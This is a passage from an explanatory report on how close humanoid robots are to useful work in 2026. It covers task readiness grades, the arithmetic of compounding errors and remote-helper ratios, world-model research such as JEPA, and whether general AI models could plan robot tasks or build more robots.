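Several of these need speed or strength as well as skill, and the duvet cover may take up to 46 minutes. At the start of September, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress — but hurdles remain* (2026) reports that humanoids struggled to hammer nails at the Beijing games in August. In mid-September, Figure's results included making beds in unfamiliar homes. That is close to Holson's bronze-medal bedroom task, which also requires two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows.

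The slower progress on the harder list suggests that the first round was achievable with an existing method, and that Holson had underestimated that method. He now expects useful home robots to be at least six years away, rather than at least 15.

### Eleven tasks, graded for readiness

A contest rewards a first success, while an employer needs to know how close a skill is to regular use. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain graded 11 handling tasks on that basis. They picked tasks that matter economically or that use widely needed skills, and considered whichever robot did each one best, humanoid or not. They excluded scripted and teleoperated robots. For each task they looked at reliability, speed, cost and transfer, then assigned one of five grades:

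1. **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
3. **Validated in lab:** robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions.
4. **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in real settings of limited scope.
5. **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially and have proven their economic value.

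| Task | Grade, February 2026 | Main gap at the time | Progress since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods | Production | Robots could barely move around | Amazon plans more sites for Vulcan |
| Sorting packages | Validated in lab | No use at a customer's site | Figure's 81-hour livestream, still not at a customer's site |
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | Paid work covered only towels and napkins | Towels in unfamiliar homes; 86 T-shirts in a row |
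| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Frequent failures on the first try | 56% across tidying, towels and beds in 30 new homes |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits | No attempt inside a cramped case | None apparent |
| Inserting small objects | Significant limits | No success with new locks or shoes | A faster key, but no evidence of new locks |
| Watering plants | Significant limits | Water on the leaves and floor | S1 watered a plant while potting it |
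| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | No robot did the whole job | Use of unfamiliar appliances, but no whole kitchen |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits | No robot removed and closed the bag | None apparent |
| Assembling furniture | Early research | A person did all the screwing | S1 assembled a kit, but not furniture |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | No robot learned recipes from a few examples | S1 cooked a pancake from one video |

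Picking goods is the only task with the top grade. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots succeed at it more than 99% of the time, and perhaps 99.9%. The objects vary a great deal, but the setting stays the same and the task is simple.

Robots have more skill with cables and small objects than the grades reflect. A robot in one study connected four kinds of plug without a failure, though it took 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug floppy cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. But these connectors are easy to reach. Inside a PC case, a robot would have to work around other parts with a poor view of the socket.

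Without transfer, teaching a robot a single skill can take thousands of demonstrations. Google DeepMind used 2,000 to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe and 3,000 to teach it a messier version. The robot succeeded 70% of the time on the easy version and 40% on the messier one. A robot that can lace only one kind of shoe has little commercial value, because a factory with thousands of identical shoes would buy a lacing machine.

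Laundry is closer to real use, but success still depends on the garment. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts and 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans, which took them at least ten times as long as they would take a person. Dyna's commercial robots avoid this difficulty by folding only towels and napkins.

Cooking has changed most since February. Rivière and Denain thought the hardest requirement was learning a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no robot had tried at the time. S1 has since done this with a pancake. Nobody has shown a robot meeting their other requirements, which include chopping the ingredients and making a pasta dish and a salad. Making one pancake is also easier than cooking a meal where the sauce can burn while the robot looks for a lid.

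Overall averages are less useful than this kind of breakdown. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports the Stanford AI Index finding that robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks. That figure is a fair warning about general housework, but it doesn't predict how often a robot would fail at a single task such as folding towels.

### How errors add up

Small failure rates matter more in a long chore than in the six-stage phone-packing job. If a robot completes each of *n* steps with probability *p*, and failures are independent, it finishes the task without help with probability *p*ⁿ. With a 99% success rate per step, it completes a 50-step task about 60% of the time. Raising the rate to 99.9% increases that to about 95%.

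Those odds assume that one failure ends the attempt. If a person fixes each failure and the robot carries on, every task gets finished, with an average of *n*(1 − *p*) help calls per task. A fifty-step task with a 99% success rate per step needs half a help call on average. As a task gets longer, the number of help calls grows in proportion to its length, while the chance of finishing without help falls exponentially.

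If the 50 steps take ten minutes and each call takes two, the fan-out formula gives these limits:

| Success per step | Tasks finished without help | Help calls per task | Most robots one person could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 5 | 2 |
| 99% | 60% | 0.5 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 | 101 |

In the middle row, a robot that would fail two in five tasks on its own could still share a helper with ten other robots, ignoring any time spent waiting for the helper. This is the best argument for putting robots on varied work before they are reliable. It also means that published success rates for whole tasks can understate how useful a robot would be with a helper.

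Real failures aren't spread evenly over the steps. Suppose a robot never fails at 49 of the steps but succeeds at the remaining one only 60% of the time. It also finishes about 60% of its tasks, but engineers know which step causes the failures. They can collect more data on that step or have an operator do it every time. A robot that fails at random steps is harder to staff, because operators have to work out what it was doing each time they are called in.

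The calculation also assumes that the robot or a person notices every failure. If the robot overlooks one failure in five, about 10% of its 50-step tasks will contain an unnoticed mistake at 99% reliability per step. At 99.9%, the figure is still 1%. An early mistake can also spoil later work. A missed screw in a cabinet may stay hidden until someone loads the shelf.

An employer can have a person inspect the finished work, but that also takes time. If each ten-minute task needs a one-minute check and, on average, half a help call, one person can support at most five robots instead of 11. Inspection is much cheaper when a machine can do it. A scale can confirm that a box contains a phone, but no device that simple can check whether a bathroom is clean.

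More capable models can also make mistakes that don't look like failures. Some versions of GEN-1.5 had learned only to put a block into a bowl, yet they sometimes sorted several blocks by colour. Generalist describes such unprompted behaviour as a strength when it helps a robot recover, but "at times a liability". Sorting blocks is harmless, but a robot that put the papers on an office desk into the recycling while tidying would not call for help, because it would not detect a mistake.

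A remote helper also cannot undo every failure. In Skild AI's tests, a person could put things right after a failed step so that the robot could continue, but some damage, such as a broken egg, is permanent. If one failure in ten does permanent damage, a robot that completes 99% of steps correctly will ruin something in about 5% of its 50-step tasks. At ten such tasks a day, it would ruin something about every two days. A crushed carton costs very little, but a scratched worktop could cost more than a month of the robot's work. Rivière and Denain consider cooking especially hard partly because a late step can spoil the food before anyone has time to help.

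A robot that can correct its own mistakes avoids many of these calls. Skild AI reports that S1 often tries again after failing, even on tasks it has never trained on, though the company gives no rate. Retrying works for a missed grip but makes things worse if the robot has already bent the pin it is trying to push into a socket.

### What a robot can remember

Long tasks also require a robot to keep a record of what it has already done. A chatbot can take a whole conversation as input, but a robot's sensors can produce up to a terabyte of data a day, or about 10 gigabytes every 15 minutes. No model can take all of that as input, so developers have to discard or compress most of it.

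GEN-1.5 has 30 seconds of memory, and a demonstration uses up part of it. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence's most recent model can remember up to 15 minutes by turning earlier observations into written notes. The notes take up much less space but lose any detail they leave out, such as a greasy patch by the handle of a pan recorded as clean.

A short memory is enough for much household work because the robot can see what remains to be done, such as a dish still in the sink. Figure's humanoid completed 61 actions in a four-minute demonstration with a dishwasher in January 2026, according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. Memory matters when a robot can't see what it has already done. It can't see whether it has salted the water or how far it has tightened a bolt, and it may not know which of two identical-looking tables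 it has disinfected.

Ordinary software can make up for some of this. A warehouse system already keeps a list of the orders it has sent out, and a cleaning company could log each room as the robot leaves it. That works if someone can divide the job into short pieces in advance. Rebuilding an engine or fitting kitchen cabinets is different, because what a worker finds in the first hour changes what needs doing in the third. These jobs take a person hours, while the most impressive robot demonstrations last minutes.

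### Varied work that robots and remote helpers can cover now

Paxton, cited in Understanding AI, observes that a substantial share of humanoid deployments involve moving rigid objects, turning packages, packing boxes or folding clothes. In all these tasks, the objects can vary within a known type, each cycle lasts seconds or minutes, and most mistakes do little harm and are easy to see.

Robots in such jobs can also handle new products, as Galbot's five-minute retraining suggests. Even if recording, training and testing took half a day, a packing line with one new product a week would lose only about a tenth of a 40-hour week. The 2026 models matter commercially because they shorten that delay, which makes robots practical on lines that change products more often.

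Cleaning and tidying are the next candidates, and hotels may suit robots better than homes do. A hotel has many nearly identical rooms with the same beds and towels, and in many hotels a supervisor already inspects the rooms and would catch some of the robots' mistakes. Nobody seems to have published results from a hotel trial, but Figure's home results allow a rough estimate of how many robots one person could support. If 44% of ten-minute tasks needed one three-minute rescue, the number would be at most eight. The true number would be lower, because some failed tasks would need several rescues and others would need someone in the room. The robots would also have to finish the rooms by check-in.

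For now, narrow autonomy with remote help cannot cover cooking whole meals, assembling furniture or most repairs, because a robot would need an operator almost full-time. Taking out the trash is a borderline case. It takes under five minutes and few mistakes are serious, but the robot must handle a bag, a door, some steps and a gate in sequence, and these differ at every house.

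## What more general AI would add, and what it would not

Many researchers think robots will need more general AI to do jobs such as cooking and repairs. They disagree about what kind, and about whether a system that can do many kinds of desk work would be much use in a kitchen.

### LeCun's claim

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made the best-known version of this argument at MIT in September 2025. According to The Mainstream, he said that none of the companies building humanoids has any idea how to make them "smart enough to be generally useful". He accepted that current technology can train robots for specific manufacturing tasks, but he thinks home robots will have to wait for major advances in AI.

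The claim is therefore consistent with a renewed contract for narrowly trained robots, and even with a profitable fleet of them if enough factory jobs suit narrow training. It rules out only their broad use.

LeCun also made a blunter claim at Davos in January 2026. He dropped the word "generally" and said no humanoid company knew how to make its robots smart enough to be useful, according to a summary of the talk, Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Toyota's decision to sign up for seven Digits after trying three for a year. His example of a 10-year-old who can clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher on the first try fits the milder version better. Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich, who shared the stage, defended current methods for narrow handling tasks.

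LeCun's remedy is a world model, a system that predicts how the physical world will respond to an action. In the MIT talk (also covered in MIT News' *What does the future hold for generative AI?*), he argued that a robot with a world model could do a new task with no training. He has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build such models, so he has a financial as well as a reputational stake in the argument.

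### Planning by prediction

In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun describes a world model as something that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state. A robot can use it to try out movements before making them. Suppose the goal is a cup on a shelf. The software generates many possible sequences of movements, predicts where each would leave the cup, and picks the best:

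chosen movements = the sequence with the smallest difference between predicted state and goal state

The robot makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again. Unlike an imitation-trained model, a planner doesn't need training examples that resemble the right movement, as long as it can predict outcomes well enough to find it.

LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), compresses camera images into an abstract description and predicts only that description, because most visual detail is unpredictable. If you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, you know that it will fall but not in which direction. LeCun argues that a model that must predict every pixel wastes computation on such details.

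The newest robot result from this approach comes from Meta and did not involve LeCun. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models on 6,692 hours of recordings from 12 kinds of robot, then tested them on one robot arm with no practice at the tasks. The model received one photo of the finished result. For context, they also tested π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model that works from written instructions.

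| Task | Largest RoboJEPA model | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 67% | 5% |
| Lift an object | 50% | 0% |
| Pick up an object and place it elsewhere | 27% | 53% |

The researchers warn that the two aren't directly comparable. They suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its training data for this arm, and a model working from a photo can't fail for that reason. But picking and placing is the closest of the three tasks to paid work, and the imitation-trained model did about twice as well at it.

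An earlier model, *V-JEPA 2* (2025), placed a cup correctly in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%, in two laboratories absent from its training data. But it had more help. The researchers supplied two intermediate photos, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. The software took 16 seconds to choose each action and was allowed 18 actions, so moving one cup could take nearly five minutes of computing. RoboJEPA plans several steps ahead in a few seconds, but it uses a cluster of processors.

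Larger RoboJEPA models performed better, while those with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. Prediction errors also fell smoothly as the researchers used more computing power, but they were already levelling off towards a floor. Zholus and colleagues conclude that the model is close to the limit of its current data and training method, so more computing power alone probably won't enable the robot to clear a table.

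Developers can also combine prediction with imitation. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) tested such a hybrid with a shelf, an object absent from its training data. Two models that lacked a world model drove the arm straight into the shelf. The hybrid approached from behind and raised its gripper higher, but still failed to reach the top level.

### What the robot makers say

In Sourcery's *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*, Figure's chief executive says that humanoids are "working now", citing living-room tidying and commercial work. LeCun never denied that a robot could learn such tasks one at a time, so these examples don't directly answer him. Figure's trials in 30 unfamiliar homes are a better answer. Their 56% completion rate is higher than LeCun's argument would suggest for current methods, though it falls well short of general usefulness.

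Adcock thinks the main constraint is data, rather than hardware or the neural network's design, according to TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026). LeCun thinks the design is wrong. Adcock will look right if the success rate in unfamiliar homes keeps climbing as Figure adds recordings, and LeCun will if it stalls at 70% or 80%.

1X and Generalist both use world models trained on video, according to Gamble's *AI for the Real World*. 1X's model predicts what should happen next, and a second model turns that prediction into movements. Both companies agree with LeCun that robots need to predict. The remaining dispute is whether they should predict images or something more abstract.

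In Stocktwits' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Putting ‘Cart Before Monkey’ With Optimus AI Hype*, Elon Musk lists real-world intelligence, dexterity and mass production as the three hardest problems in humanoid robotics. His view is closer to LeCun's than to Adcock's, but dexterity and mass production would remain problems even if LeCun's models worked perfectly.

### General models as planners

Robots can already use general language and vision models. Usually, the general model receives an instruction such as "clear the table", recent camera images and a list of what the robot can do. It chooses a step and sends a short command, such as "pick up the blue plate", to a separate movement model, which turns the command into joint movements. The general model then checks new images and continues, repeats the step or changes the plan.

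Speed is one reason to use two models. Figure's Helix 2 updates the robot's movements about 200 times a second, so a general model that took two seconds to reply would miss about 400 updates. Helix 2 runs on two processors in the robot's torso, where it takes in camera images and spoken or written instructions and controls more than 30 joints.

Google released a planning model and a movement model together. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents the planning model as an advance in understanding video, using other software tools and coordinating several robots. The movement model, Gemini Robotics 2, can make a humanoid walk, crouch and balance while it handles objects, and can adapt to a new robot body in a few hours. But *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) points out that, by Google's own figures, the model is slow and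 clumsy at the most fiddly tasks.

In November 2026, Google replaced the movement model with what Parada calls its most capable yet (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). The company tested it on more than 200 tasks, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The new model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, up from 0% with an earlier model, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75%, up from 29%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, up from 0%. On a Mercedes-Benz production line it succeeded 96% of the time, which at one part a minute would still mean a failure every 25 minutes.

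Tesla plans a similar division of labor for Optimus. Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI, would plan and direct the work, and Tesla's own software would move the robots. Gamble reports that Tesla is building one model to drive its cars and control its humanoids. No success rate for Optimus robots directed by Grok seems to be public.

Théophile Gervet, a co-founder of the robotics startup Genesis AI, thinks this division of labour could extend to the whole industry. Robot companies would supply short skills, such as grasping a handle or wiping a surface, and general AI would string them together into jobs. If Gervet is right, a robot company can sell reliable skills without developing general AI itself, and its robots will improve whenever somebody releases better AI for planning jobs.

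The objection is that planning and doing are hard to separate. Someone who picks up a glass to put it in a dishwasher holds it differently from someone about to drink from it, so the right grip depends on a later step. The plan also depends on the grip. If the glass is greasy, the sensible next step may be to put it down and use two hands, but a planner that receives only an image of a glass in a gripper may lack the information to choose that step.

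Words also convey limited information about movement. Skild AI's models did far better on unfamiliar tasks with a video than with written instructions, which are all that a planner of this kind can give. This matters less when the movement model can already perform the skill, so Gervet's division seems workable for ordinary factory work, but less so as tasks become less familiar.

A world model can narrow the gap by showing the planner what a movement would do. *World Action Planner* (2026) connects a general vision and language model to a world model and the controller that came with the robot. The world model generates images of the likely result from two camera angles. It correctly predicted how a purple can would clear the edge of a basket, although it had trained with only a green one. In one comparison, after the world model had trained on just ten exploratory recordings, the system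 succeeded at one task 70% of the time and at another 60% of the time. Those rates are good for so little data, but too low for warehouse work.

### Could an AI answer the help calls?

If a general model can plan, it might also replace the remote operator who steps in when a robot gets stuck. The savings would depend on what the robot is stuck on.

Some calls to remote workers need only a decision, such as which bin a damaged box belongs in. A general model can make that decision from the same picture the worker would see. The closest evidence is encouraging. Waymo's cars usually resolve their own questions before a human agent replies, although they use software built for driving. In Anthropic's experiments, general models also succeeded as supervisors of a pretrained controller.

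Other calls need skilled movement, such as freeing a plug that has jammed halfway into its socket. If the robot's own movement model lacks that skill, better advice won't help, and the same experiments suggest that general models lack it too.

However, some failures that look like clumsiness are missed decisions, and a general model watching the camera could correct them with a short command to let go and retry. When a grasp failed in the *VLA-JEPA* tests, two of the models kept the gripper closed because they had never learned to open it and try again. The hybrid, which had trained on videos of people, did try again. *VLA-JEPA* argues that a second attempt requires no new physical skill, only knowing when to make it.

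How much AI would help depends on which calls it handles. Suppose a robot works for 30 minutes between calls. Half its calls are decisions that take a person 30 seconds, and the other half are takeovers that take three and a half minutes. One person could support at most 16 such robots. If AI answered every decision instantly, the limit would rise only to 18, because takeovers use up most of the person's time. If AI handled the takeovers instead, the limit would be about 120.

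The savings also depend on how much help the robot already needed. In the earlier cost example, a free AI helper would save $4 per human-equivalent hour for a half-speed robot that shared its operator with nine others, and $40 for one with its own full-time operator. AI help would therefore be worth most in varied work, where takeovers are likely to be most common, but that is also where AI is least able to do them.

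One clear advantage of an AI helper over people is that a company could run more copies when demand rises. During San Francisco's power cut, requests for decisions overwhelmed Waymo's staff. A few thousand copies of a good enough model could have answered them all at once, as long as the network stayed up. But every copy could also make the same mistake. If a supplier changed its packaging and the model misread the new label, the whole fleet could send boxes to the wrong place before anyone noticed, whereas ten people would probably not all misread it.

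Nobody seems to have published a trial in which a general model took over from staff in handling a working humanoid fleet's help calls. A company with a year of recorded calls could cheaply test the model's answers by giving it the images its staff saw and comparing its answers with theirs. Testing whether the model can take control of a robot would require real robots and a person ready to step in if it failed.

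### Why digital ability hasn't been enough

In 2026, AI systems proved famous conjectures in mathematics and came to write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Over the same period, Google's best robot model scored 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Google also makes some of the strongest general models, so a lack of access to them can't explain the score.

LeCun expected this. He told Gamble that language models work well in coding and mathematics because reasoning in those fields is mostly manipulating symbols. In July 2026 he went further and called them "completely useless" for real signals such as video and industrial sensor data, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. He was exaggerating, since general models already plan robots' actions from camera images. But a standard vision and language model failed on Physical Intelligence's household tasks, which is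 consistent with a weaker version of his claim.

LeCun also bases an argument on the amount of data children take in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much as a large language model gets from all its text. This comparison doesn't explain why robots trained on video still struggle. Generalist pretrained GEN-1 on half a million hours of human activity, about 31 times as long as that child has been awake. LeCun's own V-JEPA 2 learned from a century of video, about 55 times as long. Either these models learn much less from each hour than a child does, or they are missing something the child gets from acting and touching, the gap that Brooks emphasises.

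Opportunities to practise may matter more than the amount of data. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so a model can learn from millions of attempts without a person grading them, an advantage LeCun and Manyika discuss. A robot practising a ten-minute chore gets at most 144 attempts a day, and someone has to reset the task each time, for example by putting the dirty plates back. Simulation helps with walking, where the physics is fairly simple, but less with handling cloth, food and sticky tape.

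So general ability at digital tasks isn't enough to make a humanoid useful, at least not directly. A model that could do every office job might still need thousands of hours of robot data before it could make a bed. That gap may not last, though. The jump from 0% to 93% on the toolbox lid suggests that physical skill can also improve quickly once developers find the right data or training. An AI that is excellent at research could help them find it by writing better simulators or working out which recordings are worth collecting. But it couldn't skip the physical experiments, because someone has to measure how a real duvet behaves to make a simulator match it.

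### What intelligence can't fix directly

More general AI would do little to solve some hardware problems. Overheating motors would keep a robot like the Unitree G1 idle for much of each hour even with perfect software. A good planner could schedule light tasks while the motors are hot, but heavy lifting would still require current that heats them.

A more capable AI model could shorten a robot's battery life. A robot that draws 500 watts and runs for four hours on a charge would run for only two if the model needed another 500 watts of onboard computing. Running the model in a data centre would avoid that extra drain, but the robot would then depend on its network connection, and the network would delay every response.

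AI could help with a problem like Agility's flexing circuit board without solving it. A general model might detect from the robots' logs that they fell only when they crouched, identify the cable as a possible cause, and instruct the whole fleet to keep their knees straight until a technician came. That would be valuable, and faster than waiting for engineers to see the pattern, but someone would still have to open the leg to repair it.

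Falls are the hardest of these problems to eliminate near people. A 70-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops 80 centimetres releases about 550 joules, as much as a 28-kilogram weight dropped from two metres. Better control makes falls rarer, but it can't keep a robot upright after its battery disconnects. The usual safety measure, an emergency stop that cuts the power, can itself make a legged robot fall on the person who pressed it.

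That is one reason factories keep humanoids behind barriers. Regulators might eventually allow some of these barriers to be removed if robots become smarter, since a robot that reliably recognises a person can stop in time. But safety inspectors want to know what a robot will do in the worst case, which is difficult to test when a large learned model controls it. They may also want to retest the robot whenever a software update changes its behaviour. Using a wheeled base and a weaker arm is often a cheaper way to get approval than developing a better model, though it also limits the jobs the robot can do.

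### If general AI comes first

Some forecasters expect companies to build general AI while humanoids are still marginal. The AI would then design better robots, run the factories that make them and control the finished robots. Narrow robots would matter little, because better ones would soon be available.

The argument starts from the claim that software limits robots more than hardware does. Engineers have probably built hands nearly as capable as human ones, though only as expensive prototypes, but nobody can make a robot use them as a person would. With a good enough controller, crude hardware can also do more than most people expect. Students built a two-armed robot on wheels, without sensitive fingers, that vacuumed, made coffee, folded laundry and cooked a meal with a person operating it. Its parts cost about $30,000, or about $20,000 without the operator's equipment.

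Humanoids are built from motors, batteries, sensors and electronics much like those in a car, and making them doesn't require clean rooms or the giant casting presses that some car factories use. The first models could be useful even if they stayed plugged into the wall, worked at half human speed and wore out after a year. At $20,000 for 6,000 hours of work, such a robot would cost about $3.30 an hour, or $6.70 per human-equivalent hour at half speed, before repairs and computing. That is far below the $30.50 an hour for the worker in Agility's comparison. If robots can build robot hands, the workforce that makes robots can grow along with the number of robots.

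If robots built more robots, how fast their number grew would depend on their durability as well as their intelligence. If each robot lasts a year and does enough work to produce two more, including their parts, the number of robots doubles every year. If it produces only one, the number doesn't grow. Going from the roughly 50,000 humanoids expected to ship in 2026 to 50 million a year takes ten doublings. A shortage of one part, such as the precision gears Denain and Rivière warn about, would delay every robot that needs it.

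AI could shorten the design work much more easily than the testing. To find out whether a new gearbox lasts 10,000 hours, engineers have to run one nonstop for nearly 14 months. Running a hundred at once makes the result more reliable but doesn't shorten the test. Heavier loads wear the gears out sooner but may cause failures that normal use never would. Most forecasts of very fast growth depend on companies shipping robots first and discovering their weaknesses later, which is plausible for a machine that costs $20,000 and works behind a fence.

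The forecast's most doubtful assumption is that a general AI could replace the person who operated the students' robot while it did chores. Anthropic's tests of direct joint control suggest that current general models can't. If the first general AI is general only in digital work, it would have the same crude robots and the same shortage of physical data, and it would need to do a great deal of research before it could make use of the robots' hands. It might do that research in months, but it would go faster if thousands of narrow robots had already spent years recording what goes wrong.
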